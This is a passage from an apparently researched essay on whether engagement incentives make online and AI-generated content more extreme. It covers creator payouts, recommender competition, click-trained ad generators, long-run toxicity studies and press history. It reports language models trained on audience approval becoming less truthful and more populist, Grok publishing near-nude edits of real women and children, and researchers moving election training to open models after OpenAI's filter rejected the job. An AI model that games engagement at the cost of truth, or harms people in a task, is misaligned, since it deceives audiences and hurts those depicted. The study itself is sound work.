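Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. ABC News lost 12% over the same period, and Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46%. If Facebook's change had simply rewarded outrage, Breitbart should have done better than ABC. The change also favoured friends and family over publishers, which may have mattered more to these sites than the reward for comments.

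Newsrooms get more direct feedback from headline tests like Upworthy's. But an extra negative word changed Upworthy's click rate so little that, at the site's average rate, an editor would have to show each headline roughly two million times to detect the effect reliably. An editor can't learn from one test that negativity works, but a site that publishes the winners of thousands of tests will end up with slightly more negative headlines.

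Such a test compares wordings for an existing story. Peretti's complaint was about which stories were worth producing, and there is less systematic evidence about that. Cardiff University's *Beyond Reach* describes a project that could add to that evidence by tracking how broadcasters make political news for TikTok and comparing it with their conventional journalism.

### Getting paid for rage bait

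X gave creators another reason to post provocative content when it began sharing advertising revenue with them. Payment depended on views by verified users, and creators needed millions of these views to qualify. Techpoint Africa's *Nigerian creators are turning to rage-bait to cash in on X* describes a surge in posting for engagement as Nigerian creators tried to reach that threshold.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains* that Robby Lefkowitz earned $80,000 from X, typically between $3,000 and $10,000 a month. Lefkowitz claims to stand by about 80% of his posts and says the other 20% are meant to "get the people going". So even a well-known rage-baiter may be sincere in most posts and mix in enough provocation to keep the audience reacting. This is close to the mixture of quality and tricks in the model.

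In the model, if payment doubles the value of a place in the feed from 10 to 20, the most extreme post worth making rises in quality from 7 to 15 and in tricks from 12 to 20 points. Creators put more work into their posts, but users don't benefit from it.

In April 2026 X began cutting payments for clickbait. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that X was penalising behaviour its own programme had helped to reward. X reduced payouts to 60% for accounts that mainly repost other people's material, and planned a permanent deduction for people who put "BREAKING" on every post. But according to Social Media Today, Nikita Bier promised that X would "never infringe on speech or reach", so the posts could still reach as many people as before. Such cuts give creators who want money less reason to make these posts, but they don't affect parties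 or activists who want attention.

*New rules revealed* (Pavithran) reports that X then ended revenue sharing altogether in September 2026. The replacement pays for original posts, and Mercante (2026), in *X creates a new revenue model for creators*, describes it as an attempt to attract people who publish high-quality work. The originality rule should hurt accounts that copy viral posts, but it may do little about rage bait, which can also be original.

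Advertisers could also refuse to fund provocative material, but they can end up paying for content they don't want. Zuckerberg argued in 2021 that pushing angry content for profit would be illogical for Facebook, because advertisers don't want their ads next to it. However, *Ad industry must stop funding hate, whistleblowers warn* (Breese, 2026) covers a report that YouTube makes millions from hate speech, and quotes advertising executives who consider themselves partly responsible.

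### Competition between platforms

In the model, competition between platforms should protect users. If a rival app improves and leaving becomes worth 3 points more, the advantage of an effortless post over leaving falls from 5 points to 2. The maximum level of tricks then falls from 12 to 9.6, and the quality of the post with the most tricks rises slightly.

Former platform staff described the reverse in a BBC documentary, *Inside the Rage Machine*, in March 2026. In the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, an engineer whose team at Meta had worked to reduce borderline content said senior managers told them to allow more of it to keep up with TikTok. The engineer recalled that the managers more or less blamed the falling share price. Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, said TikTok adjusted its algorithm almost weekly to gain market share. Ding began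 to notice more borderline videos, which appeared only after users had browsed for a while.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC internal research on Reels, the short-video product Instagram launched in 2020 in response to TikTok. The research found that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7% more. Another former employee said Meta gave Reels 700 staff but refused its safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. The comment figures fit the claim that Meta launched Reels without enough safeguards, but Reels and the main feed may also attract different videos and commenters.

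Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said it invests in technology that prevents people from ever seeing harmful content. Meta's denial doesn't quite contradict the engineer, who described a decision to stop limiting certain posts rather than a plan to promote them. Still, the engineer is anonymous, and the account of what managers wanted is second-hand.

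Some of the BBC's evidence was also already public in 2021. The BBC quotes an internal study warning that Facebook could "choose to be idle and keep feeding users fast-food". The Washington Post quoted the same sentence that year when reporting on Facebook's research into European political parties. The study of creators' incentives cited by the BBC and the earlier leak are therefore probably the same evidence.

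Competition helps if people switch to the app they find most worthwhile, because a platform full of tricks will lose them. It harms if they drift to whichever app is hardest to put down, since a platform may then lose users by removing gripping but unpleasant videos. The Meta engineer's managers seem to have feared losing users this way.

### Copying upward or finding a niche

When users are alike, creators compete for the same people and have to outdo one another, as Ana and Ben did. When users differ, creators in the model target particular groups. With two creators, free tricks and 100 groups whose tolerances are far enough apart, they target the 64 least tolerant groups and never tailor anything to the other 36. This is because a post mild enough for a less tolerant user is also acceptable to a more tolerant one, so it can win both.

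In 2021, Polish parties seemed to occupy different niches rather than all moving in the same direction. The far-right Confederation party had only 11 seats in parliament but 664,000 Facebook followers, more than any other party. Its head of social media said the party stayed close to the limit of what hate-speech moderators would allow. Law and Justice did not do the same, at least on its main page. The small left-wing party Razem tried short videos and sharing posts in groups, but found its posts seldom reached people outside its own circle unless there was "blood".

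Brady and colleagues' results also suggest that groups settle at different levels of outrage. People in more ideologically extreme networks posted more outrage, whatever their own politics, but responded less to likes. They may have been copying what was normal around them, though outraged people may also choose to follow extreme accounts. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen a network where outrage was common usually chose an outraged tweet on their first turn, before they had received any likes.

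Creators within a niche can still escalate. Confederation's supporters are more alike than Poles in general, so several pages competing for them would be closer to Ana and Ben's situation. Platform-wide averages could hide this, because one small community might become much more extreme while cooking and football content stayed the same. The average could also rise without anyone changing their style, if calm creators gave up and provocative ones replaced them. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to follow the same creators and their closest rivals for years and record who quits.

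## What changes when AI makes the content

A creator who wants to outdo a rival has to think of something new and spend time making it. AI reduces that work, and a company can also train an AI model on people's reactions to its output. Both changes affect the third condition for escalation, that somebody or something can supply the next step.

### More posts, more tests and trained generators

The simplest use of AI is to make more posts. The technology company Pangram estimates that 41% of long-form posts on LinkedIn show signs of AI (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?*). Such estimates are rough because AI-detection software can misclassify formulaic human writing as AI text.

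More posts can make the most successful ones somewhat more extreme even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose provocativeness follows a bell curve and the most provocative post always wins. The winner among 100 posts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the winner among 10,000 will be about 3.9. A hundredfold increase in posts therefore raises the winner's provocativeness by less than 1.5 standard deviations.

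AI can also produce many versions of a single post for a platform to test on users, keeping the best. Upworthy did this with headlines that its editors wrote. An AI model can write thousands of versions, but the platform still needs people to test them on. Suppose 12 videos are equally good, each viewer has a 3% chance of clicking, and 1,000 people see each video. By luck alone, the most-clicked video will get about 39 clicks and the least-clicked about 21. A platform that keeps the winner of such a test will often keep a video that was just lucky.

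In feedback-trained generation, audience reactions are used to train the model that generates the content. Training pools the results of many tests, so a model trained on a million comparisons could learn an effect as small as that of one negative word in an Upworthy headline and use it in a post on a different subject. Training also shifts the whole bell curve of posts, whereas generating more posts only reaches further into its tail. Whether the curve shifts toward provocation depends on what the audience rewards.

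A forecast on an internet forum predicted that a music service or short-video app would connect an AI generator to software that adjusts settings such as cuteness or colour saturation, keeps any change that raises engagement, and then tests another. Each subculture would get its own settings, and eventually each user might. The forecast called the likely result "hyperslop". Two large video companies have built systems much like the one described, though so far they have described using them for advertising.

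### Meta's ad text

In November 2023 Meta gave advertisers a tool that suggests new wordings for their ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they then trained the tool's language model on clicks. Many advertisers had already tried several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. The researchers paired a text that drew more clicks with one that drew fewer, and trained a second model, called a reward model, to give the better text a higher score:

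probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. The language model then wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring ads more likely. Training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original version and for length, because it tended to write ads that were too long, but neither penalty concerned truth or good taste.

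For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that only imitated good ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with this model and 3.1% with the other, a relative increase of 6.7%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of less than 1% to about 13%. Advertisers given this model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so they apparently liked its suggestions.

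Advertisers choose which versions to run, which is a real restraint. A dentist, for example, probably doesn't want to frighten patients to get more clicks. The model also had only one round of training, on past results, and never learned from reactions to its own ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest further rounds in which the model could try formats nobody has used and learn from how people respond. That would matter more for escalation, because a model can learn from past data only what people have already tried.

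### Kuaishou's made-to-order videos

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has gone further. Its system, which Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe, makes new videos to suit users' interests when the existing ones don't. It works in five steps:

1. A model describes every existing video twice, once for its subject and once for its style, rhythm and mood. It turns each description into four codes, with 8,192 possible values for each code.
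2. Another model looks at a user's profile and recent behaviour, and predicts the codes of the video that this user would want next. This takes about a tenth of a second.
3. A language model turns the codes, along with information about the product on sale, into a shot-by-shot script.
4. Three AI agents plan the pictures, the sound and the effects, use other software to make the video, and revise it at most twice. This takes about three minutes.
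5. The system stores the video under its codes. Nobody will wait three minutes for an advertisement, so the user sees a stored video with matching or similar codes while the system queues the missing one.

Everyone with the same predicted codes can therefore get the same video. The system tailors videos to narrow interests but hasn't reached the individual tailoring described in the hyperslop forecast.

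Cheng and colleagues train the models with a reward that can be written like this:

reward = user feedback − λ₁ × (shortfall in interest match) − λ₂ × (shortfall in quality)

User feedback includes clicks, likes, purchases and the engagement that Kuaishou's ranking models predict. A shortfall is how far a video falls below a minimum standard, and is zero if the video meets it. The software adjusts the two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, according to how far the videos fall short. Interest match measures whether the script and the video fit the predicted codes. Quality covers how the video looks, whether the sound suits the pictures, and whether the subtitles and effects work.

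No term in the reward covers social harm or whether the video is true. For example, one advertisement for kitchen cleaner aimed at new mothers might show a family cooking dinner, while another warns that dirty worktops are poisoning the baby. If both look good and match the viewer's interests, only the feedback distinguishes their rewards, and the frightening one may well get more clicks. Kuaishou could still reject it in a separate review, but this reward does not penalise the generator for making it.

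Kuaishou tested the system in its advertising business, on a platform with more than 400 million daily users, and ad revenue rose by up to 1.87%. In the paper's results, better codes raised revenue by 0.90% while the system was still choosing among existing videos. Generating videos, with the training that goes with it, added a little under 1%, although Cheng and colleagues attribute the whole gain to personalised video generation. Even a gain of just under 1% is a lot of money on a platform of this size, so Kuaishou has a strong reason to continue.

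The loop also repeats, as the model that predicts users' interests learns continuously from new behaviour and Kuaishou periodically retrains the models that write and make the videos. The published results cover revenue and video quality, but don't show whether the ads have become more provocative over time.

### A second reward at TikTok

ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, built a similar system and worried about clickbait. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) had an AI model make 12 video ads for each product and showed them to TikTok users at random, bypassing the usual ranking. Once each video had at least 1,000 views, they paired the videos with the highest and lowest click rates for each product. After training on about a million such pairs, a reward model picked the video with the higher click rate 61% of the time.

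That is only modestly better than guessing, and luck in the original tests probably explains part of the shortfall. Sound improved the predictions more than storylines or advertising features did, and Bu and colleagues noticed that ads cut in time with the music did particularly well. A generator trained on clicks may learn to provoke people, but it may also learn to time its cuts to the music.

Bu and colleagues trained another reward model on human judgements of video quality, keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The standards covered clickbait, visual faults, coherence and whether the video matched the product. They then trained the generator with each reward alone and with both together. The table shows how often the two reward models preferred the new videos to those made before this training:

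| Reward used in training | Preferred for expected clicks | Preferred for human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Human standards only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Adding the human standards lowered expected clicks by half a percentage point and raised quality by about four points. Even training on clicks alone did not make the videos worse by human standards. In a live test, the full system raised clicks by 2.7% and the rate of purchases and other conversions by 2.6%.

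This is weaker evidence than it seems that rewarding clicks need not degrade content, because the models that scored the finished videos also supplied the rewards during training. A generator can learn to make videos that those particular models score highly. A polished advertisement that frightens people for no good reason might also meet all of these standards.

Advertising is probably a favourable case, because the company's name is on the video and it wants a sale as well as a click. Someone who earns money from views by filling an entertainment feed with anonymous videos has neither restraint.

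In *NextAds*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose changing an ad between showings. If a viewer reacts badly, the software would check whether the viewer has grown tired of the ad and adjust its hook, pacing or tone. Such a system would respond to habituation automatically, as the escalation claim requires, though the new tone could be gentler as easily as harsher. A checking agent would also reject unsafe or deceptive videos before anyone sees them. Xu and colleagues made demonstrations but have not tested the full system on live audiences.

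### The test in "Moloch's Bargain"

None of these companies measured what training on reactions does to news or politics. El and Zou (2025) tried to measure this with simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*.

El and Zou used two fairly small language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They told the models to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each item. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose one.

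One training method taught the models to write more like the winning versions, and the other also taught them to predict the simulated people's comments. El and Zou then gave the trained models 1,024 new items for each task and had GPT-4o check their output for disinformation and other problems. Human review confirmed most of the 100 verdicts checked.

The most quoted result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure doesn't mean 7.5% more likes. It means that the simulated readers preferred the trained model's post 57.5% of the time, which is 7.5 percentage points better than an even split. The second figure is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. Both come from one model and one training method, and the other model's disinformation fell:

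| Model and training method | How often readers preferred the trained version | Posts with disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning versions | 55.4% | 1.66%, 3.97% |
| Qwen, winning versions and comments | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% |
| Llama, winning versions | 52.8% | 7.78%, 6.64% |
| Llama, winning versions and comments | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% |

The Llama model became more popular and more accurate at the same time, so popularity and accuracy don't always conflict. Even after improving, it produced more disinformation than the Qwen model did at its worst.

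The headline figures for elections come from two different models. The Llama model gained 4.9 points in vote share, but the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric came from a version of the Qwen model that gained only 2.4 points. The pattern is still more consistent than on social media, since election disinformation and populist rhetoric rose in both models under both methods.

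The rise in populist rhetoric is the most robust result, and it appeared again when El and Zou replaced the simulated voters' biographies with demographic profiles listing details such as age, education and income. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model described the candidate as resisting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. Rathje and colleagues found that people share posts about the other political side especially often, and simulated voters seem to have similar preferences. The increases in populist rhetoric were moderate. The largest with the original audience was from 26.7% to 30.0% of statements.

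The results for disinformation were less consistent. With the demographic audience, election disinformation did not change on average. On social media, disinformation rose for the Qwen model under one method and fell under the other, while for the Llama model it fell under both.

The content GPT-4o counted as disinformation also varies in seriousness. A news article reported that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model wrote that it had killed 80. Accuracy matters in such a report, but this error is much less serious than inventing an attack or blaming an innocent group for one.

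It is also unclear whether competition for approval caused all of the damage. On the sales task, one version of the Qwen model gained less than a tenth of a percentage point in popularity, yet the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The gain was too small for that rise to have been a trade-off for popularity. Perhaps further training on its own writing makes a model less careful, whatever the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen samples of its own writing would help test this.

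El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), closely matching the simulated audience's preference. The check covered only sales, and El and Zou acknowledge that real readers may know enough to punish invented facts, while simulated readers may not.

The experiment was also short, with only one pass through the training data, and the audience's tastes stayed fixed. El and Zou describe a "race to the bottom", but a race needs rivals who respond to each other over many rounds. To test for escalation, researchers would have to train a model, expose an audience to its output for a while, and then retrain it on the audience's new reactions.

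### Training on real votes

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used upvotes and downvotes on Reddit comments to train language models. They took about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, leaving out explicit content, and counted a comment as a success if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. They trained a reward model to predict success, then trained six small language models to write replies that the reward model would score highly.

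When the prompts were ordinary chatbot conversations, scores on a test of truthfulness fell for all six models. Toxicity, such as insults and threats, fell for five and barely changed for the other. When the prompts were Reddit conversations, three models became more toxic and less truthful, while the other three improved on both measures.

The models' general knowledge hardly changed, so they probably hadn't just forgotten facts. Scott and Roberts think the votes themselves reward popular misconceptions. The fall in toxicity could also reflect how Reddit works, since readers can vote down a comment they find obnoxious. On X, an angry reply can help the post that provoked it, so training on predicted replies might have made the same models ruder.

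These results and those of El and Zou suggest that a generator trained on approval may become less accurate without becoming less polite. The models were small and the truthfulness results varied, so this may not hold for larger models. A less accurate but polite model could still be destabilising, because polite falsehoods can also damage trust.

### What has spread so far

Most of the AI content people now see doesn't come from generators trained on feedback. Much of it is slop, meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content made with little care. 404 Media's *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here* argues that because slop costs little to make and feeds are highly personalised, its makers can try ever narrower subjects and rely on the feed to find an audience for each. The article's example is slop on Facebook about a deadly flood in Texas.

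Thousands of people post content they think might work, the recommender shows each item to the users most likely to react, and creators copy whatever succeeds. This produces much of what the hyperslop forecast described, without anybody training a generator. The process is slower than Kuaishou's system, but it needs no engineers, and it already operates in ordinary feeds as well as in advertising.

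AI rage bait fits the escalation claim better than slop, which is often merely dull or sentimental. *AI generation of rage bait* (New Media & Society, 2025) used case studies of online life to examine how AI content made for engagement contributes to harm, particularly online abuse. Case studies are good for showing how such abuse happens but much less useful for estimating how common it is.

The Independent describes a wave of racist AI videos about SNAP, the American programme that helps poor people buy food. Many showed Black women with crying children, and in one, a woman boasted of having seven children by seven men at the taxpayer's expense. One news publisher changed the headline of its article about such videos to "AI videos of SNAP beneficiaries complaining about cuts go viral", and later took the article down.

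Someone who wanted to make people angry about food aid used to need a real claimant who had said something outrageous, or at least an actor. Now they only need to type a sentence or two into an app. When real villains are scarce, people can use AI to create and post invented ones.

In early 2026, users of X asked Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly naked. Grok posted many of the results in public replies. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and X restricted the feature.

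None of this seems to have required feedback training, since people asked for the images and the software made them. Anyone with the skill and time could already have faked such a picture, but Grok made faking one almost effortless and published the result where the woman and her friends would see it. Because the replies were public, users could also copy each other's requests, so the practice could spread much faster than in private.

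Feeds devoted to AI video have had a less certain reception. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing them. Many people quickly downloaded Sora, but in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Making video takes a lot of computing power, so the closure is only weak evidence that people didn't want to watch. People can also enjoy an AI video on TikTok without wanting an app that shows only AI videos.

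### Safeguards and distaste

Companies that provide AI models can refuse to make harmful content or to let customers train a model to make it. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through OpenAI's service, the company's software flagged and rejected the job. El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training the model for sales or social media engagement.

The researchers ran their main election experiment anyway, on the two downloadable models. A political campaign with a competent engineer could do the same. Safeguards at the large AI companies therefore restrain casual users, who are numerous, more than they restrain organised groups. The safeguards also depend on what each company is willing to forbid. xAI, for example, tightened Grok's limits only after a public outcry.

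Audience distaste might be a stronger restraint, because it affects what is worth making. Hutchinson (2026) argues in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that platforms have overestimated people's enthusiasm for AI features, and expects at least one to ban AI content altogether. By August 2026, Snapchat had said it would stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed, and Pinterest let users choose to see less AI content. YouTube had limited what people could earn from AI copies of other creators' work, and Meta had withdrawn an Instagram option for making AI images of other users by mentioning their profiles.

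Most of these measures target content because AI made it, whether or not it is provocative. Snapchat's rule applies equally to AI-generated content showing a kitten and AI-generated content showing a riot. It would not cover a post by a person who had asked a language model for the most infuriating way to phrase an opinion.

The effect of people's distaste for AI content depends on what they dislike about it. If they dislike clumsy pictures and lifeless writing, a generator trained on feedback will get fewer clicks when it produces them and learn to avoid them. If they dislike AI content however good it is, they need a reliable way to recognise it. Meta's plan to limit recommendations of unlabelled realistic AI media could help these people, provided Meta can detect AI media that creators haven't labelled.

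AI could also let creators add more sensational tricks before users leave. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, users put up with these tricks only if a post is otherwise good enough, so creators can use more of them if AI makes quality cheaper to produce. This is an inference from the model, and nobody seems to have tested it. In the earlier example, halving the cost of quality while leaving the cost of tricks unchanged raises the limit on tricks from 12 points to almost 17. The post would be better researched, better filmed and funnier than before, but the user would still get nothing out of it.

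## Whether content has grown more extreme, and what holds it back

If media have been escalating for years, their content should be measurably more extreme than it used to be. Researchers have tested this by using software to score large collections of comments, tweets and headlines. Online commenters seem about as rude as they were in the 1990s, but American politicians have become less civil and headlines more negative.

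### Three long-run measurements

The largest study, *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024), covers about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The oldest are from 1989, on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web, and the newest are from Twitter in early 2023. The researchers scored the comments with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. They counted any comment that scored above 0.6 as toxic.

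Most of their 25 collections were less than 10% toxic. Seven of them consist of discussions about news:

| Platform | Period | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1992–2005 | 9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2016 | 6% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 19% |
| Reddit | 2018 | 9% |
| Telegram | 2018–2022 | 2% |
| Twitter | 2020–2022 | 7% |

Usenet had no engagement-based ranking, yet its news discussions were slightly more toxic than Twitter's were many years later. The outlier is Voat, a largely unmoderated rival to Reddit that attracted people whose communities Reddit had banned.

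This is good evidence against the idea that online conversation was polite until feeds made it hostile. It is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the study mostly compares different platforms in different periods. About three quarters of the comments come from Facebook news discussions between 2009 and 2016, and only about 1% come from Usenet.

*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) examines how individual users changed, using nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, people tended to become less toxic the longer they used either site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. That is what escalation would look like, but Wikipedia has no engagement-ranked feed, so ranking on the site can't explain the reversal there. People may have brought habits from other platforms,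 or politics may have become more hostile everywhere at once.

Politicians' tweets show a clearer rise. For *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Frimer, Aujla and colleagues ran a classifier on all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found that incivility had risen 23% in a decade. The British Psychological Society reports that the average was still only 14.5 on a 100-point scale by 2019, which implies it started near 12. If it kept growing at 23% a decade, the average tweet would take about sixty years to reach 50. Frimer and colleagues attribute part of the rise to politicians learning from positive feedback, much as ordinary users learned to post outrage when it earned them likes.

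*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used language models to label 23 million headlines published between 2000 and 2019 by 47 outlets popular in the United States. The headlines became decidedly more negative, and anger, fear, disgust and sadness became more common in them (Reason, *U.S. Headlines Expressing Anger, Fear, Disgust, and Sadness Increased Hugely Since 2000*). But a headline can express fear without being provocative. "Thousands flee wildfire" is frightening and may be accurate, so some of the trend could reflect changes in what outlets covered.

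### Why the results can differ

The three main studies cover people with different incentives. Members of Congress and news publishers need attention and have staff who track it, while most commenters lose little if nobody replies. A rise among professionals and no change among commenters fits the idea that creators respond to rewards better than the idea that the whole public has become used to rudeness. If the whole public had, commenters should have become ruder too.

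Counting comments also misses changes in what people see. Suppose 7% of comments are toxic in both 2010 and 2020, but those comments get 7% of all views in 2010 and 20% in 2020. A study like Avalle's would report no change, even though the toxic share of what readers see had almost tripled. A ranking system could produce this result, so a steady rate of toxic comments does not show that feeds have stayed the same.

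Researchers also usually can't collect comments that moderators have deleted. If users became more abusive and moderators deleted more of the abuse, the remaining comments could look the same as before. Measured toxicity would rise if moderators deleted less, even with no change in what users wrote.

A classifier trained on recent judgements may also score old Usenet comments as more toxic than they seemed at the time, because people there casually used some words that many readers now find offensive. It can also miss newer insults. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, found people referring to Jews as "tiny hats" or with a picture of a juice box. Software not trained on this code would probably score these posts as harmless.

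Retraining the classifier every year would catch new coded terms, but if the people who label the training examples have grown used to insults, they will rate them as milder, and the new classifier will understate the rise. A fixed classifier is better for measuring whether content has become more extreme. Researchers who want to know whether it breaks more norms would need judgements people made when the content was published.

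### The yellow press, tabloids and talk radio

The history of newspapers goes back further, but it consists mostly of famous episodes rather than scores. Five years after Warren and Brandeis complained that each crop of gossip became the seed of more, William Randolph Hearst bought the New York Journal and set out to beat Joseph Pulitzer's World. Hearst hired away much of Pulitzer's Sunday staff, and the two papers competed with crime, scandal and lurid stories about Spanish rule in Cuba. When the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, the Journal treated the explosion as an attack and offered a $50,000 reward for the culprits.

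The content escalated for about three years. Covering the war with Spain had been extremely expensive, and Pulitzer made the World more restrained afterwards. Hearst carried on, but when an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901, readers remembered that the Journal had printed an editorial that seemed to defend political killing. People boycotted Hearst's papers and burned effigies of him, and he soon renamed the morning edition the American. The sober New York Times had cut its price to a penny in 1898 and roughly tripled its circulation within a year. Some readers had apparently been buying sensational papers partly because they were cheap.

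The retreat ended in the 1920s, when New York's new tabloids started another contest. The Evening Graphic printed staged photographs of events that no camera had recorded, with celebrities' faces pasted onto actors' bodies. In January 1928 the Daily News filled its front page with a photograph of Ruth Snyder dying in the electric chair, which a photographer had taken with a camera strapped to his ankle. Execution photographs never became a regular feature, although by Warren and Brandeis's logic this one should have prompted something worse. The Graphic struggled to attract advertisers and closed in 1932, while the somewhat milder Daily News became the best-selling newspaper in the country.

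British tabloids escalated their methods as well as their content. In July 2011 the public learned that the News of the World had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. Large advertisers pulled out, and the owners shut the 168-year-old paper within days.

American talk radio became harsher and stayed that way. In 1987 the federal regulator dropped the rule requiring broadcasters to air contrasting views. Rush Limbaugh's combative show went national the following year, and many stations copied it. In 2012 dozens of advertisers left after Limbaugh called a law student a "slut" for supporting insurance coverage of contraception, but the show continued until his death in 2021.

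Howard Stern's radio show is one case of what happens without a legal limit on indecency. After regulators proposed a large fine for indecency in 2004, the broadcaster Clear Channel dropped Stern, who moved in 2006 to satellite radio, where the indecency rules did not apply. He was then free to become steadily cruder, but in later years the show became better known for long and often sympathetic celebrity interviews.

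These cases are more consistent with short bursts of escalation than with endless escalation. They are only partly reassuring, because newspapers had a restraint that personalised feeds lack. Everyone who bought the Journal got the same front page, so a picture that thrilled one reader might drive another away, whereas a personalised feed can show the picture only to readers it thrills.

### Meta's loosened rules

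Meta eased its moderation in January 2025, providing a partial test of the effects of such a change. It lifted restrictions on some political topics and kept using automated systems to find illegal and severe material, but relied on users to report most lesser violations. It also began recommending more political content, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Meta tracks violations by their prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. This is better than counting posts, since it reflects what people see. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, the figures in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) give this series:

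| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

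The share roughly tripled in a year and a half, to about two views in every thousand. It is hard to tell how much of that increase is real, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that retrained reviewers had labelled the samples differently, which changed the measurement partway through. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that spring's increase to the company's efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake. Together with the fall after Meta adjusted its detection software, this is fairly good evidence that moderation reduces how much of this content people see.

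Most other categories changed little. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and Meta says the prevalence of hateful conduct has stayed consistent. But prevalence includes only content that breaks the current rules, and the new rules let users call gay people mentally ill, for example. A post that did so would have counted as a violation in December 2024 but not in February 2025, so the measured prevalence could stay level even if people saw more of these posts.

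Outside groups report much larger increases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts, but also mentions that the total number of comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing one by the other gives a less dramatic picture:

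| Type of comment | Number before and after | Per 10,000 comments, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800, 7,600 | 8, 14 |
| Hate | 6,900, 30,000 | 31, 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700, 39,900 | 71, 71 |

The fourfold rise in threats matters to a politician deciding whether to hire a bodyguard, but the rate per comment is a better guide to whether comments became more extreme. Threats and hate became about 1.7 times as common per comment, which is still a substantial rise in the worst material, while bullying did not change.

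Looser moderation is a plausible cause, as Meta's automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods. But Donald Trump also returned to the presidency that January, which gave people new reasons to be angry with Congress. The comparison has no control group, such as comments on the same politicians' pages on other platforms. If the researchers collected all the comments at the same time, Meta had more time to delete the older ones, which would make the first period look cleaner than it was.

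An earlier study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, had the same problem with counts and rates. The Jerusalem Post reported that antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to nearly 30 in February 2025 and stayed there until the count ended in April. In response, Meta told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that the ADL's own report had noted a fall in the rate of such comments. A jump followed by a plateau is consistent with a looser limit letting more comments through, whereas escalation would have kept raising the number, but two months is a short time in which to detect it.

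### What the Instagram tests found

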